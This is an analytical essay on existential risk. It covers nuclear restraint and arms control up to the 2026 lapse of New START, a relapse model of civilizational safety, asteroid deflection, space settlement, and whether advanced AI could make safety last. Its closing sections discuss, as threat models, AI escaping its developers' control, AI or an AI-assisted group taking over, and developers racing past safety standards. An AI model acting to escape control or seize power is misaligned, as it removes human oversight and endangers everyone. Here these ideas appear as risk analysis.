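Neither fear nor moral disapproval prevents a launch by mistake. In 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the following year their governments set up a direct line. The United States also began fitting its weapons with coded locks, so that a thief or a rogue officer could not set one off. Such measures make accidents and unauthorized launches less likely, but they do not stop a leader who has decided to attack. Leaders would also still have little time to decide whether to launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World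 nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

Safeguards can create new dangers. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan describes an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that was circling near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The crew was watching the early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, they could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it. The plane caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at the same time, just as they would have in an attack.

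Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist, thinks scholars give safeguards too much credit. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that some nuclear explosions were avoided for reasons unrelated to control, or even because control failed, for instance when someone disobeyed. A historian who assumes that every peaceful outcome shows good management will be overconfident about the next crisis.

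Deterrence, norms and safeguards affect the yearly risk of nuclear war, and chance determines whether a war happens at that level of risk. Luck is therefore compatible with the other explanations, whereas the taboo and deterrence compete with each other. If deterrence, norms and safeguards had together held the risk to 0.5% a year, about a third of worlds like ours would still have had a nuclear war within 77 years. Pelopidas's examples therefore don't show that safeguards are useless, but they are a reason to doubt that the risk was ever very low.

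### Would more nuclear states make peace safer?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire them. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, attributes the limited spread to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspections, and American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Those promises cannot explain why Sweden and Switzerland went without the weapons, since neither country had such a promise. Tannenwald thinks the weapons' changing reputation also mattered.

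All this assumes that fewer nuclear states are better, which Waltz disputed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that letting nuclear weapons spread slowly would make the world more peaceful than limiting their spread. In his view, war isn't worth fighting once each side can destroy a few of the other's cities, and even a weak or reckless government can understand that.

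Scott Sagan replied that the armed forces, which handle the weapons, don't behave like Waltz's careful governments. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is fully armed. They may leave weapons where an enemy could easily destroy them because moving them is inconvenient, and they may hide accidents instead of learning from them. New nuclear states may also lack strong civilian control over the military.

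India and Pakistan provide the best test. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held Kashmir and started a war that killed around a thousand soldiers. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had kept the fighting small. Sagan thought they had helped cause it, because Pakistani officers expected their bombs to protect them from a full Indian response. In May 2025, as Kristensen and Korda report, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments deliberately kept the conflict from going nuclear, which supports Waltz. But India was still willing to strike these bases, and if Pakistan had mistaken the strikes for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, it might have felt pressure to use them.

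Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make wars rarer, he could be wrong that they make people safer. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2% yearly chance of a war that kills a million people. If both acquire nuclear weapons, the chance falls to 0.2%, but the war would kill 50 million. War is now ten times rarer, yet expected deaths rise from 20,000 to 100,000 a year. The comparison is even worse for human survival, since a regional conventional war carries almost no existential risk.

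### Has the danger fallen?

The table compares four periods. The counts for 1962 and 1983 are approximate, and the number of nuclear-armed states in 1983 depends on whether one includes South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs.

| Period | Nuclear-armed states | Warheads worldwide | Limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | About 30,000 | None |
| 1983 | 6 or 7 | About 60,000 | Partial limits on missiles and missile defences |
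| Late 1990s | 8 | Falling steeply | Binding limits with inspections |
| 2026 | 9 | 12,187 | None in force since February |

The number of warheads is a poor guide to the chance of war. There were half as many in 1962 as in 1983, but the Cuban missile crisis was probably more dangerous than the events of 1983. There were far more warheads in the late 1990s than there are today, but Russia and the United States had little to fight about then. Tannenwald (2022) recalls that the fear of war between them receded and many people hoped the weapons would stop mattering. The annual risk probably fell after 1962, rose in the early 1980s, fell again when the Cold War ended, and has since risen. *Strategic Assessment 2025* (NDU Press, 2025) judges that the risk of nuclear war between great powers is now the highest since the Cold War.

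Arms reductions matter more for how bad a war would be than for how likely one is. The world total has fallen by 83% from its 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of that drop came in the 1990s, after the political conflict had ended, so the treaties may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745.

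Newer weapons also create risks that the totals don't reflect. In 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. It carried conventional warheads but can also carry nuclear ones, and a country under attack could not tell which were coming. Some missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. Kristensen and Korda explain that one such missile could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, which gives a government in a crisis a reason to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed.

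### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, was New START, signed in 2010. It mainly limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*). Russia suspended compliance in February 2023, saying that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible, but promised to respect the limits on weapons (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended. The United States had not formally answered when it expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted one that also dealt with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join talks.

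For the first time in more than half a century, nothing caps the US and Russian nuclear arsenals (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. At the end of September, talks on a replacement had still not begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*,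 2026). Negotiations followed that statement, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

The gains of the past sixty years can disappear at different speeds. A legal limit ends on a fixed date, and inspections can stop overnight. Loading stored warheads onto missiles and bombers takes longer, but if all nine countries did it, the number deployed could more than double, from about 4,000 to 9,745. Building the roughly 58,000 new warheads needed to return to the 1986 total would probably take decades, although the United States built about 18,000 in the 1950s alone.

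People have made living with nuclear weapons safer without getting rid of them, but they have to keep the risk low. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1% a year, the chance of a century without one would be 37%. If better relations and safeguards cut the risk to 0.25% a year, the chance would be 78%. But if the improvement lasted only 30 years and the risk then returned to 1%, the chance would be 46%, only 9 percentage points higher than with no improvement.

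### AI in nuclear command systems

AI now contributes to many of the networks that governments use to monitor and control their nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and Korda. Secrecy makes the extent hard to judge, but analysts assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, training staff and routine monitoring. They don't think governments rely on it to choose targets, advise leaders in a crisis or authorize a launch. The UN General Assembly has adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of using AI in these networks.

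AI could affect stability even in a support role. Better monitoring might catch a false alarm sooner. Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because radar had not confirmed it. But if one AI system combined the satellite and radar data before an officer saw them, the officer might have no independent way to check its conclusion.

### Comparison with pathogens and AI

Engineered pathogens and advanced AI differ from nuclear weapons in most of the ways that made nuclear restraint possible.

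| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the means | Nine governments | Some governments and many skilled laboratories | A few leading developers, and many users of copied models |
| Visibility of materials | High: reactors, enrichment plants and silos | Low: small rooms and ordinary equipment | High for large data centres, low for a finished model |
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars for experts | Hundreds of millions or more to train a leading model, little to copy one |
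| Cost of restraint | Low, since unused weapons still deter | Low for weapons, higher for medical research | High, since the benefits come from use |
| Verification | Difficult, but inspectors have done it | Very difficult | Possible for computing hardware, harder for what it is used for |

One experiment has already demonstrated the low cost of making a pathogen. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the researchers were experts, but the same approach could in principle produce smallpox.

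Deterrence carries over least well. It works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A pathogen could spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and a group that wanted to destroy civilization would not fear retaliation. Threats might still stop one government from using AI against another, but they would not prevent an accident or stop an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

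A taboo works better for pathogens than for AI. Most governments already regard biological weapons as illegitimate, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on these weapons, and a norm that nearly everyone accepts does not stop the few who reject it. So many people use AI every day that a general taboo on it is hardly possible. A narrower one could cover particular uses, such as letting AI authorize a nuclear launch. Nuclear restraint also required unusually little sacrifice, because a country could keep the main benefit of its weapons without firing them. An AI developer that holds back gives up profits and scientific results, and perhaps a military advantage for its country.

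Control of scarce materials carries over in part. Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips that few companies can make, so governments could track the chips somewhat as they track uranium. Tracking works only until training is complete, because a finished model is a file that someone can steal or publish. Nobody can then recall every copy the way an owner can dismantle a warhead. In biology, companies that make DNA to order are a similar control point, though a weaker one if laboratories can make their own.

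Safeguards against mistakes carry over best. The United States could put coded locks on its nuclear weapons without trusting the Soviet Union, and a laboratory or an AI company can likewise improve its containment without waiting for its rivals. Direct lines between governments and prompt reports of accidents would also help with all three technologies. But each safeguard has to be more reliable when more people have the technology. If nine governments each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 0.09% a year. To keep the total that low with 10,000 laboratories, each laboratory's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 11 million.

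Nuclear restraint also had time to develop. In the 1950s, American officials still talked about using the bomb in ordinary wars. The hotline between Washington and Moscow came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after it. For most of those 23 years, no more than five governments had nuclear weapons. If a dangerous pathogen design or AI model reached thousands of people within a few years, they would have far less time to develop similar restraint before someone made a fatal mistake.

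## Could low risk be kept for centuries?

Restraint that takes decades to develop can end quickly, as New START did. A civilization that reached existential security would have to keep it through wars, revolutions and changes of belief. How long the civilization survives depends as much on how often the danger returns as on how soon the first period of danger ends.

### What a relapse costs

A simple model, made for this report as an illustration, shows the effect. A civilization is always either in peril or in safety. In peril, catastrophe strikes at rate r and the civilization escapes to safety at rate μ. In safety, catastrophe cannot strike, but the civilization relapses into peril at rate λ. All three rates are constant and given per century.

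Let T be the expected time to catastrophe for a civilization in peril. The peril lasts 1/(r + μ) centuries on average, because either catastrophe or escape can end it, and it ends in escape with probability μ/(r + μ). A civilization that escapes has 1/λ centuries of safety on average. It then falls back into peril, again with an expected time T ahead of it. Therefore

T = 1/(r + μ) + [μ/(r + μ)] × (1/λ + T).

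Multiplying by r + μ gives (r + μ)T = 1 + μ/λ + μT. Subtracting μT from both sides and dividing by r leaves

T = (1 + μ/λ)/r.

The table uses r = 0.2 and μ = 1 and starts from the perilous state.

| Average length of a safe period | Expected time to catastrophe | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape from peril | 5 centuries | 14% | practically nil |
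| 1 century | 10 centuries | 37% | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 10 centuries | 55 centuries | 73% | 18% |
| 100 centuries | 505 centuries | 82% | 71% |

Each perilous period has a one-in-six chance of ending in catastrophe, so a civilization goes through six of them on average, with five safe periods in between. The safe periods lengthen its history, but its total time in peril averages five centuries in every row.

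Relapse also limits how low post-peril risk can be. If safe periods last 100 centuries on average, the chance of relapse is about 1% per century, and one relapse in six ends in catastrophe. That amounts to a risk of about 0.17% per century, even though the safe periods themselves carry no risk. Lowering the risk to Thorstad's 0.1% would require safe periods averaging about 16,700 years, roughly three times as long as people have had writing. Because the relapse rate never falls, catastrophe is certain in the end. A civilization would have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if relapses became rarer quickly enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

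Quick recovery can make up for frequent relapse, since T depends on the ratio of μ to λ. If a civilization relapsed every ten centuries but usually escaped within about a decade, its expected survival time would be 505 centuries, the same as if it relapsed every hundred centuries and took about a century to escape.

### How long institutions last

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that international institutions founded now might last several centuries, but he finds it much harder to believe that they or their successors would still be reducing risk millions of years from now. In his simplest model, an institution that removed all existential risk for five centuries and then failed would add only five centuries to humanity's life expectancy.

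Few societies have lasted as long as the safer rows of the table require. *Contact Inequality* (2020), an astronomy paper about the likely age of other civilizations, reports that the lifetimes of past human civilizations fit a constant hazard with a mean lifetime of 336 years, though it acknowledges that the sample is neither representative nor unbiased. If the pattern is real, old civilizations were as likely to fall in the next century as young ones. If safety ended whenever a civilization did, λ would be about 0.3 per century and T about 22 centuries.

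Constitutions are usually much shorter-lived. *Well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) describes a study of some 760 national constitutions adopted since the American one took effect in 1789. They lasted 16 years on average, and only about ten in Africa. Only half of constitutions last more than nine years, according to the publisher's description of the researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), or nineteen years, according to another description of the work by Elkins and colleagues. If a safe period typically lasted nine or nineteen years, T would be about six centuries, hardly better than if the civilization never reached safety.

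Constitutions vary widely around these averages. If every constitution had the same constant hazard, with a mean life of 16 years, the chance that any of 760 would last the 237 years from 1789 to 2026 would be below 1 in 3,000. The American constitution, which has lasted that long, is therefore probably sturdier than most, not just luckier. Elkins and colleagues find that crises endanger constitutions but good design can substantially lower the risk. Durability also has a drawback. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often so that past generations would not govern living ones.

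The value of λ depends on how long the protection itself works. A constitution or a state can end without a relapse. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its arms control obligations, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory. A protection can also fail while the document survives, as when the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against biological weapons.

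Arms treaties have too short a history to show whether they could last for centuries. Three of the main agreements between Washington and Moscow have ended: the limits on missile defences after 30 years, the ban on medium-range missiles after 31, and New START after 15. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years and the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests for 63. Both have many members, so one government's departure would not end them, though it could still do great harm.

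Success can also cause people to drop a protection. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Stopping was sensible because the vaccine has side effects. But most people born since then have no immunity, which would matter if someone rebuilt the virus from mail-order DNA. Some governments keep vaccine stockpiles for this reason. People in a civilization that had been safe for five centuries would also be tempted to save money by dropping precautions that nobody alive had seen used.

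Several institutions together can keep risk low for longer than any one of them could. Suppose any one of three institutions could keep risk low on its own, and each lasts 50 years on average and takes five years to replace. If they fail independently, all three will be out of action at the same time about once every 2,200 years. But a world war or a popular ideology could bring them all down together. A single world government would have no such backup. This estimate doesn't consider whether AI could hold institutions to their purpose for much longer.

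### Can defence stay ahead of attack?

Safety would depend less on institutions if defences were cheap, automatic and hard to overcome, as Shulman expects them to become against biological threats. Vaccines alone would be too slow against a fast-spreading disease. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine came in December. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days. If monitoring detects a new disease when 1,000 people have caught it, and the total doubles every week, about 20 million people will have caught it after 100 days. If other measures lengthen the doubling time to a month, the total will be about 10,000. A vaccine can therefore prevent more infections if the disease is detected early and barriers to infection slow its spread.

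Barriers also work against pathogens nobody has identified. If each infected person would normally infect four others, and filtered air, ultraviolet light and good masks stop 80% of infections, each person infects only 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Someone designing a pathogen could try to evade a known vaccine or delay the symptoms, but would find it much harder to evade a filter that removes particles of every kind. An attacker could still choose a disease that spreads by another route, such as food or insects. People would also have to maintain the filters through long periods without a pandemic.

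Software may offer a more lasting defence. AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most programs, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Programmers often look for such bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't cover every case, since even a ten-byte input has about a trillion trillion possible values. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its AI model Claude write mathematical proofs that cover every input up to a set size.

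EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that no input under 64 megabytes can make any of 239 compiled fuzz tests crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check. The tests span 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. A separate program verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, whereas such proofs used to require years of expert effort.

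A smarter attacker can't overcome a correct proof the way a new pathogen might evade a vaccine. But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state, on a mathematical model of the computer. Here the model was a particular type of processor running one sequence of instructions at a time. The libraries may also contain other bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use the term for many different things. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers one hard-to-catch kind of bug, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work but doesn't crash. For example, a payment system might let a customer claim the same refund twice.

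Attackers can also target whatever has not been proved secure. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, engineers have made 990 of them secure, and each of the other ten has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one does is still 65%. Defence gains a lasting advantage only when proofs cover nearly everything an attacker can reach, and even then an attacker could bribe or deceive the people who run the system.

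### Asteroid deflection

Some defences, unlike air filters and software proofs, could themselves be used as weapons of mass destruction. In 1994 Sagan and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro considered plans to use nuclear explosions to push asteroids off a collision course with the Earth. They warned that anyone who could do this could also push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the odds of discovering a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth during the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could turn one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth's path in 2070. Astronomers then knew of only about 100 near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, of which perhaps one a century would pass close enough to redirect, but the estimated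 total was about 2,000. With a nearly complete catalogue, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and redirect it into the Earth.

Deflection could remove at most the natural risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, or about 1 in 500,000 per year, so it would make people less safe if catastrophic misuse were more likely than that. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* recounts that Sagan thought misuse was almost certainly more likely than a real need for the technology. He and Ostro therefore recommended tracking asteroids but developing the means to deflect them only after astronomers found a real threat, which would probably leave decades to prepare. Comets from the outer solar system were an exception because they might give only a few months' warning. They made up as much as a quarter of the serious danger, so waiting would leave a risk of up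 to about 1 in 20,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro thought a system that could stop these comets was probably unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a report from the charity Founders Pledge, considers this fear exaggerated. (SSSB stands for "small solar system body".) Making an asteroid miss the Earth takes much less precision than making it hit a small target, and defenders who saw it coming could push it away again. The report cites a RAND study which found that such a weapon would take at least months to arrive. A state could threaten its enemies more effectively with nuclear missiles, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find contagious biological weapons much cheaper.

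Sagan and Ostro accepted that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but didn't think the effort would differ by orders of magnitude. The Founders Pledge report gives good reasons to think misuse is unlikely, but gives no estimate of its probability to compare with 1 in 500,000 per year. The benefit of being able to deflect asteroids has shrunk since 1994, because astronomers have now tracked the vast majority of dangerous ones. In 2022, without waiting for a threat, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

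Thorstad uses this case to challenge the hope that a rich society can make itself safe just by spending more. Without deflection technology, more spending could pay for food stockpiles but could not stop a large asteroid. Developing the technology might increase the risk, since he expects people to use it for mining and military purposes too. Not every kind of protection has this problem, but a larger safety budget does not guarantee a lower hazard.

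### Settling other worlds

Sagan's answer to the time of perils was to leave the Earth. He wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", to stay alive. If five self-sufficient worlds each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be about 1 in 3,000. Survivors on the remaining worlds could resettle the lost ones.

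In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the Earth's biosphere is a single system and so more fragile than several would be. He cites a traditional estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. At that rate, about 10 such impacts would be expected over the billion years or so that the Earth will stay habitable, and humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival unless people develop the technology to prevent impacts or live elsewhere. He accepts that refuges and food stores on Earth would help, but thinks many such measures could work better in space.

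But natural disasters are a small part of the present danger. Thorstad notes that Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. If settling other planets removed that risk, along with the risks Ord attributes to climate change and nuclear war, his estimate of the total risk would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.5%. Most of the rest comes from engineered pathogens and AI. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over the Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and people who had designed a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to other planets.

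Distance would help more against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A flight to Mars takes at least six months with present rockets, so with most diseases, an infected passenger would fall ill before arriving. But a colony could outlive the Earth only if it made its own air, food, medicines and computer chips. Nobody has built a self-sufficient settlement even in Antarctica, where the air is breathable. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the claim that space settlement will soon end the present danger.

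This argument is weaker against the claim that settlement could limit the damage from later relapses. Suppose settlement came too late to help with the present peril but cut r from 0.2 to 0.02 in every later one. With a relapse every ten centuries, T would rise from 55 centuries to about 470. Such a reduction in r would require settlements that don't all depend on the same computer networks and can't all be destroyed by the same weapon.

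Settlement could also create new enemies. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), quoted in the Founders Pledge report, Daniel Deudney argues that asteroid attacks become "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". Colonists on Mars would have easier access to asteroids and might already be moving them for mining. The Earth's stronger gravity also makes it an easier target than Mars. An attacker on Mars would escape the consequences of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, which any attacker today would suffer.

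The report replies that deflecting an asteroid would still be easier than aiming one, and that political divisions might cut across planets instead of setting Mars against the Earth. It also expects such advanced societies to have better weapons than asteroids, such as powerful energy beams that arrive almost instantly. That is a reason to worry less about asteroids, but hardly about war between planets.

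Émile Torres fears that space settlers would evolve into different species with incompatible values and live in constant fear of one another. Ćirković replies that people would become more diverse even if they stayed on Earth, where they could attack each other far more easily, and that preventing diversity would take severe repression. He also thinks distance would make war between stars nearly impossible. An invasion force would take years to arrive, giving defenders time to prepare, and an aggressor who wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars.

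These advantages depend on interstellar distances. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours and weapons could arrive within months. At 1% of the speed of light, a ship would need more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star. So a spacefaring civilization would probably spend centuries with several armed worlds close enough to destroy one another before any settlement was far enough away to be safe.

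## Would advanced AI end the dangerous period?

To stay safe for thousands of years, a civilization has to keep its protections working through changes of government and belief. No human institution has done that for long enough, but advanced AI might. Shulman, for example, predicts that AI police could enforce treaties for billions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues against expecting the dangerous period to be short, but he expressly leaves AI out. If he is right that wisdom, wealth and space settlement are not good reasons to expect a short period, AI is the main remaining reason.

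In the relapse model, AI would help by making safe periods last much longer. Lengthening them from an average of 10,000 years to a million would raise the civilization's life expectancy from about 50,000 years to about five million. But AI that arrives at the end of the first peril would not reduce the one-in-six chance of dying during it, and building the AI adds its own step risk.

### One authority at the top

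In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named the kind of world order that could provide this safety. A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that everyone else had a reason to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

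Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as the distrust that keeps rival nuclear powers armed. One with superhuman AI might also spot a dangerous experiment or hidden weapons laboratory early enough to stop it. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions while people pursued their own goals.

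A singleton could form by agreement, perhaps after a terrible war, or because one group gained a decisive technological lead and stopped others from catching up. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. This trend is weak evidence that the whole world will unite, because outside enemies often drove earlier unions and a united world would have none. The number of independent states has also risen since 1945, as empires broke up.

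Bostrom's main worry, much like Caplan's about world government, is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization, with no rivals or neighbours to correct it. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself to reduce this danger.

### How AI could hold an institution to its goals

Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies could prevent internal challenges. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a fuller mechanism in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that an institution run by AI at least as capable as people could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

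The mechanism starts with computers' ability to copy a file exactly and repair damaged copies by comparing them with others, whereas people pass on their values imperfectly. Suppose a description of an institution's goals takes up ten million bits, roughly a long book, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about ten errors a year. If the institution kept three copies and corrected each bit every year by majority vote, the vote would produce a wrong bit about once every 33,000 years. With five copies, it would do so about once every ten billion years. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy.

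People can come to interpret a text differently even if its words stay the same, as when judges reinterpret an old constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing minds as well as documents. The founders could save an AI that understood their intentions, and their successors could restart it whenever they disagreed about how the goals applied to a new situation.

The institution also needs loyal staff. Caplan thought totalitarian regimes softened because old leaders died and their successors lost faith. An AI workforce would not have to hand over to a new generation. The institution could copy systems it had already tested, compare the copies with the stored originals, and replace any that had changed.

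To survive disasters, the institution could keep copies of its AI systems, its goals and the knowledge needed to rebuild in many places. If a disaster struck once every thousand years and had an independent 50% chance of destroying each of 20 sites, it would destroy all 20 about once in a billion years. A deliberate attacker could coordinate strikes on the sites, so their chances of survival would not be independent. The strongest version of the argument therefore assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself.

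This argument addresses whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century could shape the very long-run future. He admits that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The paper Riedel later co-wrote fills much of that gap. Its case for exact storage is strong, since computers already correct errors in this way. Its case for loyal staff is weaker, because it requires developers to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose, and an exact copy of a flawed system has the same flaws.

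### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

A single group is most likely to gain a decisive lead if AI improves extremely quickly, for instance because AI systems take over designing better ones. Thorstad questions this scenario, known as an intelligence explosion, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that progress can stall at whichever step is slowest to improve, and that physical limits constrain hardware. He also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence.

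In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) reply, in effect, that research effort could grow fast enough to outpace these obstacles for a while. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the combined research capacity of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year. At 4% a year, a 50-fold increase takes a century. Once AI matched the whole human research workforce, 25-fold annual growth would produce the same increase in about fifteen months. They accept that progress would be slower where it depends on slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development, and that limits on electricity and chip production will eventually constrain growth in computing power.

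Thorstad's doubts are mainly about how fast AI will advance. If he is right, rivals have more time to keep up, and a takeover by one leading developer becomes less likely. Countries could still agree to set up a lasting AI institution after decades of gradual progress, but people would have to live with the other dangers until then.

### A century of dangers in a decade

Rapid progress could also create new dangers before AI could deal with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress about a century of technological development into less than ten years. They reject the common view that AI will solve every other problem if it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, and will take over if it is not.

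To show what such speed would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and riskier.

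People do not think ten times as fast when technology advances ten times as fast. If thinking, negotiation and institutions did speed up by the same factor, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that faster growth shortens the danger holds only if safeguards speed up too. If a century of progress carries a risk of 0.2% a year, a civilization has an 82% chance of surviving it. Making the same progress in a decade raises that chance to 90% if the yearly risk is five times as high, but lowers it to 74% if the yearly risk is fifteen times as high. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they don't claim that fast progress would be more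 dangerous overall than slow progress.

Several of the dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list would undermine the reasons nuclear peace has held. A country with highly effective missile defences could attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might strike first. A much larger industrial economy could also build far more nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a full-scale war with today's arsenals probably would not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but one with arsenals many times larger might.

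Rapid technological progress would also bring new weapons. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment. Enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth could fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so a government or company might build them in secret. Machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule could make medicines, but also organisms that the human immune system is poorly equipped to fight. The same progress would bring better defences, including germ-killing ultraviolet lights and better protective equipment, and make people rich enough to buy them. The danger is greatest if the weapons arrive before these defences.

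Superintelligent AI could help only with problems that were still open when it arrived. A group might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and then control the superintelligence that could have stopped it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this risk probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier when AI systems are helping people who already have power. New institutions can also take years to negotiate, and a superintelligent adviser might not speed that up much. These are good reasons to doubt that aligned AI would automatically end the dangerous period, though it might still do so later.

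### Several AI powers

If no singleton forms, several countries or companies may each control very powerful AI. They would still have reasons to fear one another, and a developer that took shortcuts on safety could pull ahead of more careful rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that careful developers might then lower their standards to keep up.

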